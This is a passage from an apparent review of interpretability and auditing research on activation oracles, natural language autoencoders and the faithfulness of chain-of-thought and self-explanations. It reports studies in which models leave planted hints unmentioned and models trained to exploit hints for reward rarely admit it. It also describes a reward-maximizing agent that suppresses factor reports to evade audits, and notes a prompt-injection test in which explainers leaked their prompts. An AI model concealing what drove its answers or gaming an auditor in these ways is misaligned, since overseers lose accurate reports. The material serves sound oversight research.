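Other researchers had trouble getting useful answers from the public oracles. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), 49.4% of responses to 77 questions were generic. When asked what a model was uncertain about, an oracle often answered that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of most attempts at a math problem. More specific answers were often invented. When a model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle's answer mentioned the letters of the word BANANA.

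Correct answers can also be misleading. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text near an activation and answers from that text. Such an answer reveals nothing that a person couldn't learn by reading the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to fix these problems by training on text the target model wrote itself, using activations from several layers, and avoiding tasks that text inversion can solve. It reports modest but significant reductions in vagueness and hallucination.

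The question can also cause an oracle to give a false answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. They also point out that an oracle can base a false answer on what the question mentions. For example, an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can easily guess "yes". An NLA receives no question, so a mention of Russian in its description is better evidence than the oracle's answer.

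*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared oracles with NLAs by asking readers to pick out the true account of an activation. Readers did somewhat worse with an oracle's answer than with an NLA's description. However, the oracle received only one generic request, so the comparison didn't test whether a well-chosen question would improve its answer.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

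Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction can't show that a description is a good explanation. They imagine an activation described first as occurring on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the activation, which may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part characterizes it by giving its role in producing the output.

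If the first clause is enough to reconstruct the activation, deleting the second doesn't lower the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, affects the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction. Researchers could distinguish these versions by changing the activation, because each version implies different behavior from the model.

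The loss gives two descriptions the same score if they lead to the same *ĥ*, whatever they claim. We can't tell from this how often a real NLA writes false descriptions.

Researchers have changed a model's behavior as predicted by editing descriptions of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" the most common endings.

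That test is weaker than it looks, because adding a vector that means "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model in the same way, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edited words did not name the answer, so making the model more likely to write those words could not explain the result.

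Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal link between the activation and the output, but argue that the steering tested the description and the reconstruction score did not. They add that, as with test awareness, the activation need not be a belief, since a mere record of the instructions would respond in the same way. Auditors can still use steering to check what an activation does, and they may not need to know whether to call it a belief.

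Šekrst and Geld recommend that an auditor test a characterizing clause by editing it and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the clause. If it does, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the original and new reconstructions and checks whether the model's behavior changes as the clause implies.

Their interpretation of the deletion test is less convincing. They argue that if the score measured truth, all false claims would count equally. Related false claims count for more than unrelated ones, so they conclude that the score measures closeness to the activation instead. But a false claim can be partly true. A description that names the wrong Korean king still correctly places the text in Korean history, so a score that rewarded partial truth would produce the same ranking.

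In another respect, Šekrst and Geld are too generous to NLAs. They think descriptions usually identify the right activation but are wrong about its role. In the experiment with the false start, nearly all the claims that helped identify the activation were also false. A false claim can still help identify an activation, just as asking for the doctor in the red coat can help you find someone at a party who is actually a nurse.

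Šekrst and Geld also propose that developers report identifying clauses separately from characterizing clauses, and publish the error rate for checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for uncheckable ones. Separate reporting would help readers see which claims still need a test. The lower bound is harder to justify. Claims about a model's reasoning are probably less reliable than claims about its text, but Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that nothing guarantees the two rates are the same, and neither rate limits the other.

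### Does training make descriptions less true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat as training continued. If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, further training should have removed the false ones. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, the control's share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage.

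Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and used another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to check each assertion in the descriptions against the text. An index of confabulation rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index doesn't measure only false claims, because it also counts writing defects such as unfinished sentences. But the share of assertions that the text contradicted or failed to support also rose. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names.

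The findings differ but don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers used different models, warm-start summaries and judges. Larger models may also produce better verbalizers. Lek and colleagues tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that 92.6% of assertions were unsupported or contradicted for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 76% for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They did not apply their judge to the Claude NLAs, so we don't know whether size explains the difference in findings. None of the three experiments found that ordinary training made descriptions more accurate overall.

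This is less surprising because a verbalizer that can't identify the king in a text must either guess or say something vaguer, whereas the deletion test compared false claims with true ones. If naming the wrong king from the right dynasty brings *ĥ* closer to *h* than "a Korean king" does, training will reward the guess.

Another measurement by Lek and colleagues fits this account. They asked a reader model a question with two possible answers, such as who lent the book when the text was "Alice lent Bob a book". The reader saw either the right description or the description of a very similar text with the opposite answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book". The natural log of the probability it gave the correct answer was higher with the right description, and this gap grew from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 during training, so the descriptions came to carry more specific information.

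Most of the growth, however, came from the wrong description doing more harm. The benefit of the right description over no description rose only from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49. Specific claims help a reader when they are right and do more damage when they are wrong, and training seems to have increased both effects.

### Rewarding more than one guess

Lek and colleagues point out that the loss penalizes some true descriptions, or at least fails to reward them. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the verbalizer correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor must still output a single vector of length 1. If it outputs (1, 0), the squared error is 0 or 4, with an average of 2. Without the description, the same output has a squared error of 0, 4, 2 or 2, which also averages 2. The description therefore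 does not reduce the average error, even though it is true and informative.

In general, the lowest possible loss for a description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Anything true that leaves this average unchanged goes unrewarded.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the description and a noisy copy of the activation to the reconstructor, which has to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5). This is almost as close to (0, 1) as to (1, 0), but the word "horizontal" in the description rules out (0, 1), so the reconstructor can estimate the activation much more accurately. The reward adds up the results over many levels of noise. In this example, the description's reward is about log 2, the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

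The table compares Flow-NLA with the ordinary loss. For the last column, a reader model used the description to predict whether the target model would answer a user, refuse, or ask for clarification.

| Model and training | Unsupported or contradicted assertions | Writing defects per description | Accuracy on questions about the text | Score for predicting behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% | 74.9 |
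| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% | 82.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, ordinary | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% | 73.6 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% | 69.6 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported assertions by 8.5 to 17 percentage points with little change in accuracy on questions about the text. However, it scored slightly lower on predicting behavior in two of the three models, and its training was more delicate. An earlier version of the reward failed because the reconstructor's outputs became too similar to one another.

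Even with Flow-NLA, most assertions lacked support. The new reward still doesn't check the text, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward unsupported wording. It is also unclear why the new reward helps. The example with four vectors shows how Flow-NLA rewards true information that the ordinary loss ignores, but not why it would discourage made-up claims. Lek and colleagues add that they ran the models differently, which limits how much of the improvement they can attribute to the new reward.

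### More layers and a fact-checker

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) took the more direct approach of rewarding accuracy. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B in the ordinary way for 500 steps, then for 50 more with an extra reward from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude scored each description from 1 to 9 by comparing it with the text so far and with four continuations the target model might write. It gave the most credit for specific, correct claims and almost none for vague ones.

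The extra reward made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but its main drawback was that the NLA became worse at detecting concepts that researchers had injected. To test this, researchers add a direction for a concept, such as a particular animal, to the activations and check whether the description mentions it. Bazzani and Mossing don't explain the decline, but the reward itself may be responsible. An injected concept is in the activation but not in the text, so a judge given only the text could mistake a correct report of it for an invention. If so, the reward could make NLAs worse at finding things that don't appear in the transcript, which is what auditors most want them for.

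Bazzani and Mossing first tried penalizing false claims throughout training. The verbalizer made fewer of them, apparently by becoming vague. For example, one text announced an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola, both wrong. The supervised NLA mentioned an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university, which is correct but much less informative. When they applied only 50 steps of supervision, a vagueness score rose from 3.2 to 3.6, which they considered acceptable.

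They also built a multilayer NLA, whose verbalizer reads 28 layers at once, although the NLA still reconstructs only one. An ordinary NLA reads a single layer, but for some models trained to hide a secret word, the word was easier to recover from an earlier layer than from the one the NLA had trained on. The multilayer NLA was better at finding those secret words and detecting injected concepts, and about as good as the ordinary NLA or better on the other tests.

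Adding a learned average of earlier activations helped with guessing when a book was written but made little difference on other tasks. The version with all three changes (many layers, earlier activations and the brief accuracy reward) beat the ordinary NLA on most tests.

More input can also encourage copying. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer 12 neighboring activations directly, its longest word-for-word match with the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. Quotations are true and help reconstruction, but an auditor who has the transcript learns nothing from them.

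An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This worked badly for secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging in the rest diluted them. It worked better in tests where a tool was broken and the model silently made up the missing information. Signs of this appeared throughout the made-up passage, so they became clearer as the stretch widened, until it extended beyond the passage. An auditor therefore has to guess the length of the relevant passage before choosing how much to average. Also training the NLA on averages made it better at finding secret words and injected concepts in wide stretches.

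Descriptions with false details can still be useful. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age or native language of a text's author, or the period when a book was written. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions were less useful to a stronger reader.

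Two of their tests come closer to the characterizing claims that worry Šekrst and Geld. In one, the target model answered a math problem without writing any reasoning, and a judge looked for a plausible method in the description. In the other, the target model chose a wrong answer that a misleading mark had pointed to, and the judge had to decide from the description whether the mark had caused the mistake. The researchers knew whether it had because they had also run the question without the mark.

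Both scores improved in the first 100 training steps. After that, the math score declined even as reconstruction kept improving, and the score for the misleading mark stayed flat whatever the researchers changed. The decline suggests that mentioning a method is useful to an auditor but contributes little to reconstruction, so other material gradually replaces it. For the misleading mark, Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activation contains little about what the model would have answered otherwise. If they are right, a better reward would not help, because a verbalizer can only guess at what the activation doesn't contain.

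## Do explanations written by language models name what drove the decision?

An auditor can ask a model why it answered as it did, or read the chain of thought it wrote before answering, instead of reading its activations. Developers also use language models to explain what other systems are doing. Researchers test all these explanations in much the same way, by changing the input and checking whether the explanation named what affected the output.

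### The planted-hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this test in 2023. They added a cue to the prompt that favored one answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The cue changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought rarely mentioned it.

Researchers have since applied the test to reasoning models, which learn in training to write long chains of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 such models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions:

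1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The models switched in 10,276 cases. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

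The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint and on the scorer. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compared Claude's verdicts with those of a second scorer, which searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint said about the wrong option | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
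|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude was instructed to count a hint only if the answer depended on it. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that a professor favors B, says it will check, and then argues for B on other grounds, presenting the answer as its own work. The phrase search would count this as faithful, but Claude probably wouldn't. Of the 2,034 cases with a professor, 883 passed the phrase search and panel but not Claude, while 2 passed only Claude. Changing the scorer moved Qwen3.5-27B from first place to seventh.

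The rates at which models acknowledge hints are hard to compare between papers. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but used blunter hints, a different judge and possibly a newer version of the model. Most such tests also put the cue in the user's message, and *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) finds that faithfulness varies with where the cue appears.

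Young also ran each question without a hint only once, so some models may have been wavering between two options and switched for a reason other than the hint. In those cases, a chain of thought that didn't name the hint as the cause would be accurate. Repeating the original question, or adding a neutral sentence as long as the hint, would show how often models switch answers without a hint.

The hints also all pointed to wrong answers, which may give a model more to comment on. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Unacknowledged helpful hints also matter to an auditor, because a model that relies on leaked answers without saying so looks more capable than it is. In the 2025 experiments by Chen, Benton and colleagues, models that learned in training to exploit hints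 for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Users often see only the final answer. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that the models suppress these acknowledgments in their answers. That may be too strong, because the prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask for an explanation. A short reply leaves out most of the reasoning, including parts the model has no reason to hide.

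### Influence that never becomes a sentence

A suggestion can also affect a chain of thought without appearing in it. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, asked two small models to judge people's accounts of ethical disputes, with and without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The researchers searched 500 responses from each model and found at least 4 and 113 that acknowledged it. (These counts include responses that the suggestion may not have changed, so they are not comparable with Young's rates.)

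Im and colleagues measured the suggestion's effect by holding a written response fixed and comparing the model's next-token probabilities at each position with and without the suggestion. This reveals shifts too small to change the text. They then trained a small module to edit the activations at a middle layer so that one set of probabilities turned into the other. They used the module to identify the positions that mattered most, and tested these by copying the model's own activations from one run to the other.

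A substantial part of the suggestion's influence passed through the question itself and through line breaks, indents and punctuation, rather than through words that state the reasoning. When the researchers removed this influence at these positions, Gemma became more likely to write that it would "determine", rather than "choose", whether the author was in the wrong. A reader of the chain of thought would have no reason to connect the verb with the suggestion.

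### Answers changed by irrelevant text

A hint such as a leaked answer key is evidence about the answer, but unrelated text can affect a model too. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) adds sentences such as "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" to questions on other subjects and identifies attention heads whose attention to the added sentence coincides with weaker support for the correct answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that irrelevant or random text slightly but significantly lowered the score of the correct answer in all but one of the models tested. In *NanoKnow* (2026), the small model nanochat was consistently less accurate when its prompt contained distractor documents alongside the document with the answer.

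Text that looks irrelevant can also help a model answer. Llama-3.1-8B's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia, the top completions shifted to words such as "Spanish". The added sentence says nothing about Argentina, but it shows that the completion should name a language, so a faithful explanation would have to mention it.

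These experiments measured answers, and there is much less evidence on whether explanations mention the irrelevant text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 almost always answered "I don't know" when given an irrelevant passage, and describes one case in which the model identified the passage as unhelpful but still answered correctly. The irrelevance was easy to detect because the passage was supposed to contain the answer and obviously didn't.

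In a more worrying example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), adding one sentence about religious affiliation to a loan application changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the financial details were identical. The model's reasoning did not cite religion as a factor. This is the worst combination for an auditor, because an irrelevant detail changes the decision and the explanation omits it. The example comes from an automated search for factors that change decisions and mostly go unmentioned. Because the search looks for these omissions, it can show that they exist but not what share of all explanations contain one.

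Such omissions are unsurprising because a model receives only one version of the prompt and has no record of how it would have answered without the extra sentence. Unless it can detect the sentence's effect in its own activations, it has no evidence that the sentence influenced its answer.

### Measuring what an explanation predicts

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects to planted hints because newer models increasingly resist them, which leaves few cases to score. (Hints still changed 20–45% of answers in Young's test of open models, depending on the model.) The paper proposes measuring whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input, which doesn't require misleading the model. An explanation that gives the model's real criteria should help with that prediction.

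Suppose a model has decided that a patient has heart disease and explained why. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's details and the decision, but not the explanation. It also sees a similar patient and predicts the first model's decision about them. It then predicts again with the explanation. The measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

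An NSG of 1 means that explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made predictions worse. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%, which is 7.4 of a possible 26 points, or an NSG of 0.28.

The experiment covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models, including four of the 18, acted as predictors. The experiment used 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and employees who quit. In six of the datasets, the pairs were real records that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible combinations, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. The seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas for self-driving cars.

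Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. NSG rose with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%, meaning that predictions were worse with its explanations than without them. Some of the shortfall from a perfect score is unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict. But for Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have scored 78%, compared with 36% for predictors using its explanations.

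### Spurious attribution and critical omission

The paper also describes two ways explanations went wrong. A spurious attribution gives importance to a feature that doesn't influence the model, which makes the explanation a distracted one. A critical omission leaves out a feature that does influence the model. The paper gives an example of each but doesn't report how often they occur.

The spurious attribution comes from a dilemma about a car with failed brakes. Continuing straight would kill the four men inside, while swerving would kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

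In both versions, the models chose the option in which the men died. This suggests that gender influenced them. Neither explanation mentioned gender, so the case is also an omission. The evidence that the attribution was spurious is weaker, because the models may have preferred staying on course but given gender more weight. Making both groups the same gender would test this, since a model with no preference for staying on course shouldn't consistently choose it.

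In the example of a critical omission, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted from 1994 census data that a woman earned more than $50,000. Its explanation called her job as an executive manager the dominant factor and discussed the gender pay gap, but didn't mention that she was White and had never married. For an otherwise identical woman who was Black and divorced, it predicted less than $50,000.

That pair changed two features at once, so it doesn't show whether race, marital status or the combination mattered. Each model answered each question only once, and a close decision could have gone the other way by chance. An auditor who found this case should change one feature at a time and repeat each version before accusing the model of racial bias.

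Across the datasets, the paper found little sign that explanations systematically hide the use of protected characteristics. In the income data, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make an explanation more likely to mislead all five predictors. Changing their education made this 1.6 times as likely, and in the breast cancer data, changing whether a patient had received radiation therapy made it 1.83 times as likely. The paper concludes that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant features. These results are reassuring about the average explanation, but they don't rule out particular cases like the loan decision that changed with religion.

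### Reported and measured importance

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, compared explanations with measurements more directly. They divided each input into factors and asked five Qwen and DeepSeek models to rate the importance of each factor to their answer from 0 to 1. They then edited each factor three times and recorded how often the answer changed. The score for an explanation is

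1 − average of (reported importance − measured importance)²

The average score was 0.965 on math problems, 0.783 on questions about several paragraphs, 0.709 on questions designed to reveal social bias, and 0.458 on yes-or-no questions about common sense. These scores are less impressive than they look, because someone who reported 0.5 for every factor would never be wrong by more than 0.5 and would always score at least 0.75. The models' averages on the last two kinds of question were below 0.75.

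In one bias question, Helen and John answer difficult math questions in an interview. Helen does badly, while John does well and gets the job. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" when asked who is good at math, and its explanation scored 0.14.

| Factor | Reported importance | Measured importance |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (gender) | 0.0 | 1 |
| Behavior | 1.0 | 0 |
| Context | 0.7 | 0 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 1 |
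| Wording of the question | 0.1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model hiding the influence of gender and overstating factors that had none. I doubt the measurements can support this. The passage answers the question by describing how each person performed, so it would be strange if behavior had no influence. If the gender edit swapped the two names, the correct answer would become "Helen", and any model that uses the passage should change its answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the measured importance of individual factors depends on how they make the edits.

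Another of their cases has a similar problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied "Not provided in the text" to a question about ten paragraphs and named one paragraph as the basis for its answer, but editing any of the ten changed the answer. Zhang and colleagues call this a failure of introspection. However, they used a different prompt for the edited versions and counted an answer as unchanged only if the wording matched exactly after minor clean-up, so a reply such as "Not stated" would have counted as a change.

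The main result, which doesn't depend on these cases, concerns a model that earns a reward for accurate reports when an auditor can check only some of the factors. Suppose the auditor mostly checks factors that the model rates as important, and that changing a certain factor changes the answer half the time. The auditor makes only a rough estimate from three edits, so an honest report of 0.5 still receives an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.08, when checked. A report of 0 receives no penalty because the auditor never checks it.

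If the auditor instead chooses factors without regard to the report, the false report of 0 has an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33 when checked, and the model does better by reporting honestly. Adding a bonus for each important factor the auditor verifies doesn't solve the original problem, because the model can then do better by exaggerating factors that don't matter.

A simulated agent that always maximized its reward reported 36.9% of factors as having no importance when the auditor used its reports to choose which factors to check. Reserving 10% of the checks for factors chosen independently of the report made about 98% of its reports truthful. Three scoring formulas produced the same pattern, so how the auditor chose what to check mattered more than the formula.

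Real models also switched between honesty and suppression almost every time when the prompt listed the expected reward for each report, but they adapted much less when it only described the auditing policy. The incentive therefore probably doesn't explain most errors in today's explanations, but it could become a problem if developers train models on such rewards.

### When the explainer watches another system

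A language model that explains another system may have even less information about what drove the decision. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studied an active inference agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. Such an agent keeps an explicit estimate of the state of the world, with its uncertainty, and chooses actions expected to keep the estimate accurate and bring about preferred outcomes. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini then explained each action in a sentence. These models are old, but the experiment's design is still useful because the researchers could read the agent's estimate directly.

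They caused three kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing corrupted data | Added 600 megawatts to ten successive demand readings | None of 30 explanations flagged a problem |
| Justifying wrong actions | Asked why the agent took an action that pointed the wrong way | GPT-4o and Claude justified 16 of 20 actions, Gemini 19 of 20 |
| Following planted instructions | Put instructions in a text field attached to the readings | All three models revealed information from their prompts; other attacks had mixed results |

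In the first test, the false readings moved the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. The explanations fluently described this estimate and the resulting actions. They were faithful to the agent, but an operator reading them would wrongly think that demand had risen.

It isn't clear that the explainers could have done better. In one example, the reading was 480 megawatts above the forecast, while the agent's ordinary error was about 403. The explainer also saw only one time step at a time. Raval and colleagues did not try larger errors or compare the explainers with a simple statistical alarm, so they can't say whether the explainers missed an obvious problem or had little to notice.

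The second result depends on the prompt, which asked why the agent chose the action and so implied a good reason. An action counted as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the agent's planner rated an action in the opposite direction as better. The explainer wasn't given the planner's ratings, so it had to guess at the agent's reasons, much as an NLA verbalizer guesses at details that an activation doesn't contain. A fairer prompt would ask whether the data supported the action.

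The 80% rate comes from only 20 cases per model, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. All the cases came from about eight days of data, and the researchers did not record exactly how they chose them. The evidence for the third failure is weaker still, because they did not report the number of attempts for each attack and two of their summaries disagree about some results. They suggested remedies for all three failures but tested none.

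### Unreliable and still informative

The planted-hint results and the NSG results can both be right, because the first test whether an explanation mentions one particular influence, while the second measure whether explanations help on average. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations had an NSG of 34%, even though one of them left out whatever had reversed the model's income prediction.

A positive NSG is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it first appears, because most of the gain came from information that another model could supply without special knowledge of the decision. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, NSG fell only from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. Across all five families, the substitutes kept roughly 88–95% of the gain. The models'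 own explanations did consistently better than the substitutes, which supports the paper's conclusion that models have some special knowledge of their own decisions.

The explanations may still be true, since models that give the same answer may do so for similar reasons. Part of the benefit may come from correcting a bias in the predictors. In cases where the answer stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% of the time with one. An explanation that only made the original decision sound firm might also reduce this error somewhat.

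I think self-explanations are worth reading as a quick source of factors for an auditor to test, and developers may be able to improve them by training models to predict how they would behave if the input were edited. The factors that explanations omit are a bigger problem. An auditor who edited only the factors that Claude Sonnet 4.5 named in the income case might well have confirmed that the woman's job mattered and never tried changing her race or marital status.

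## How can an accurate explanation still mislead its reader?

The explanation in the income case was unfaithful because of what it left out. But a faithful explanation can also mislead, because the reader has to interpret it. People may mistake a pattern in the data for a cause, apply an explanation for one person to everyone, accept whatever fits their beliefs, or trust an explanation just because there is one.

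### Reading a pattern as a cause

An accurate attribution can mislead a reader who takes it as a description of the world rather than of the model. Suppose a lender's model subtracts points for each credit card an applicant has, because applicants with many cards often fail to repay. A rejected applicant is told, correctly, that her cards lowered her score. She would be wrong to conclude from this that owning cards makes people default.

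Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), created a similar situation for 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a model that predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, and charts explaining it. The researchers had deliberately changed the recorded age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000. Analysts sometimes fill in missing values this way. The model therefore learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be well paid.

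Six participants used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. The chart of the age curve shows part of the model itself, so it is faithful to the model. One of these participants noticed that age 38 seemed to have the largest positive influence on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participant had read the model correctly, but the pattern doesn't hold for real 38-year-olds. The other five participants used SHAP on a different model. Across both groups, only four of the 11 questioned the pattern.

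Readers can make a related mistake with model internals. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens, a method that turns the activation at each layer into the words it comes closest to. One student gave a model the text "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly at several middle layers, but the final layer gave "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The logit lens shows only what is encoded at a layer, so "steward" may have played no part in the answer. A reader who concludes that the model first arrived at a stereotyped answer and then corrected it is therefore going beyond the evidence. The student doubted that the result supported firm conclusions about the model's general behavior.

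### Taking one case for the rule

An accurate explanation can mislead a reader who applies it to other cases, because most explanations cover a single output. Suppose an insurer charges extra for a powerful car only if someone under 25 will drive it. Marianne shares a powerful car with her 21-year-old daughter, so a faithful explanation of her price mentions the engine. If Marianne advises a neighbor with no young drivers to save money by choosing a smaller engine, the advice will be wrong.

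Marianne comes from an experiment by Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*. They asked 80 people with no expertise in AI or insurance to advise her about the SHAP explanation of her car insurance price. Each person saw one of four versions. Some versions added background about the model and insurance, and some let people explore how the price would change with other inputs. Participants then answered "true", "false" or "don't know" to 22 statements. Some statements tested whether they realized that an input could affect another customer's price differently.

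| Version | Correct answers (out of 22) | Satisfaction (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP explanation only | 14.4 | 3.65 |
| With background | 15.9 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.3 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.1 | 4.79 |

Guessing true or false at random would score 11 on average, so even the best version left a lot of misunderstanding. Adding background raised the score by about one answer, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Background and exploration both significantly raised satisfaction. A developer who measured only satisfaction would conclude that exploration had worked, though it had no measurable effect on understanding.

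The scores combine several kinds of question, so they don't show how many people mistook Marianne's explanation for a general rule. Bove and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues with the opposite result, in which interacting with a model improved understanding but not satisfaction. Bove and colleagues suggest that people expect so little openness from insurers that any extra information pleases them.

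### Seeing one's beliefs confirmed

People are good at finding reasons for whatever a chart shows. In a follow-up survey by Kaur and colleagues, one participant, shown a genuine explanation, approved of a model for treating widowed people as more likely to have high incomes, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. Another participant found it sensible that education, marriage and race pointed to a high income, but the researchers had shuffled the labels on that chart so that the least important inputs appeared as the most important.

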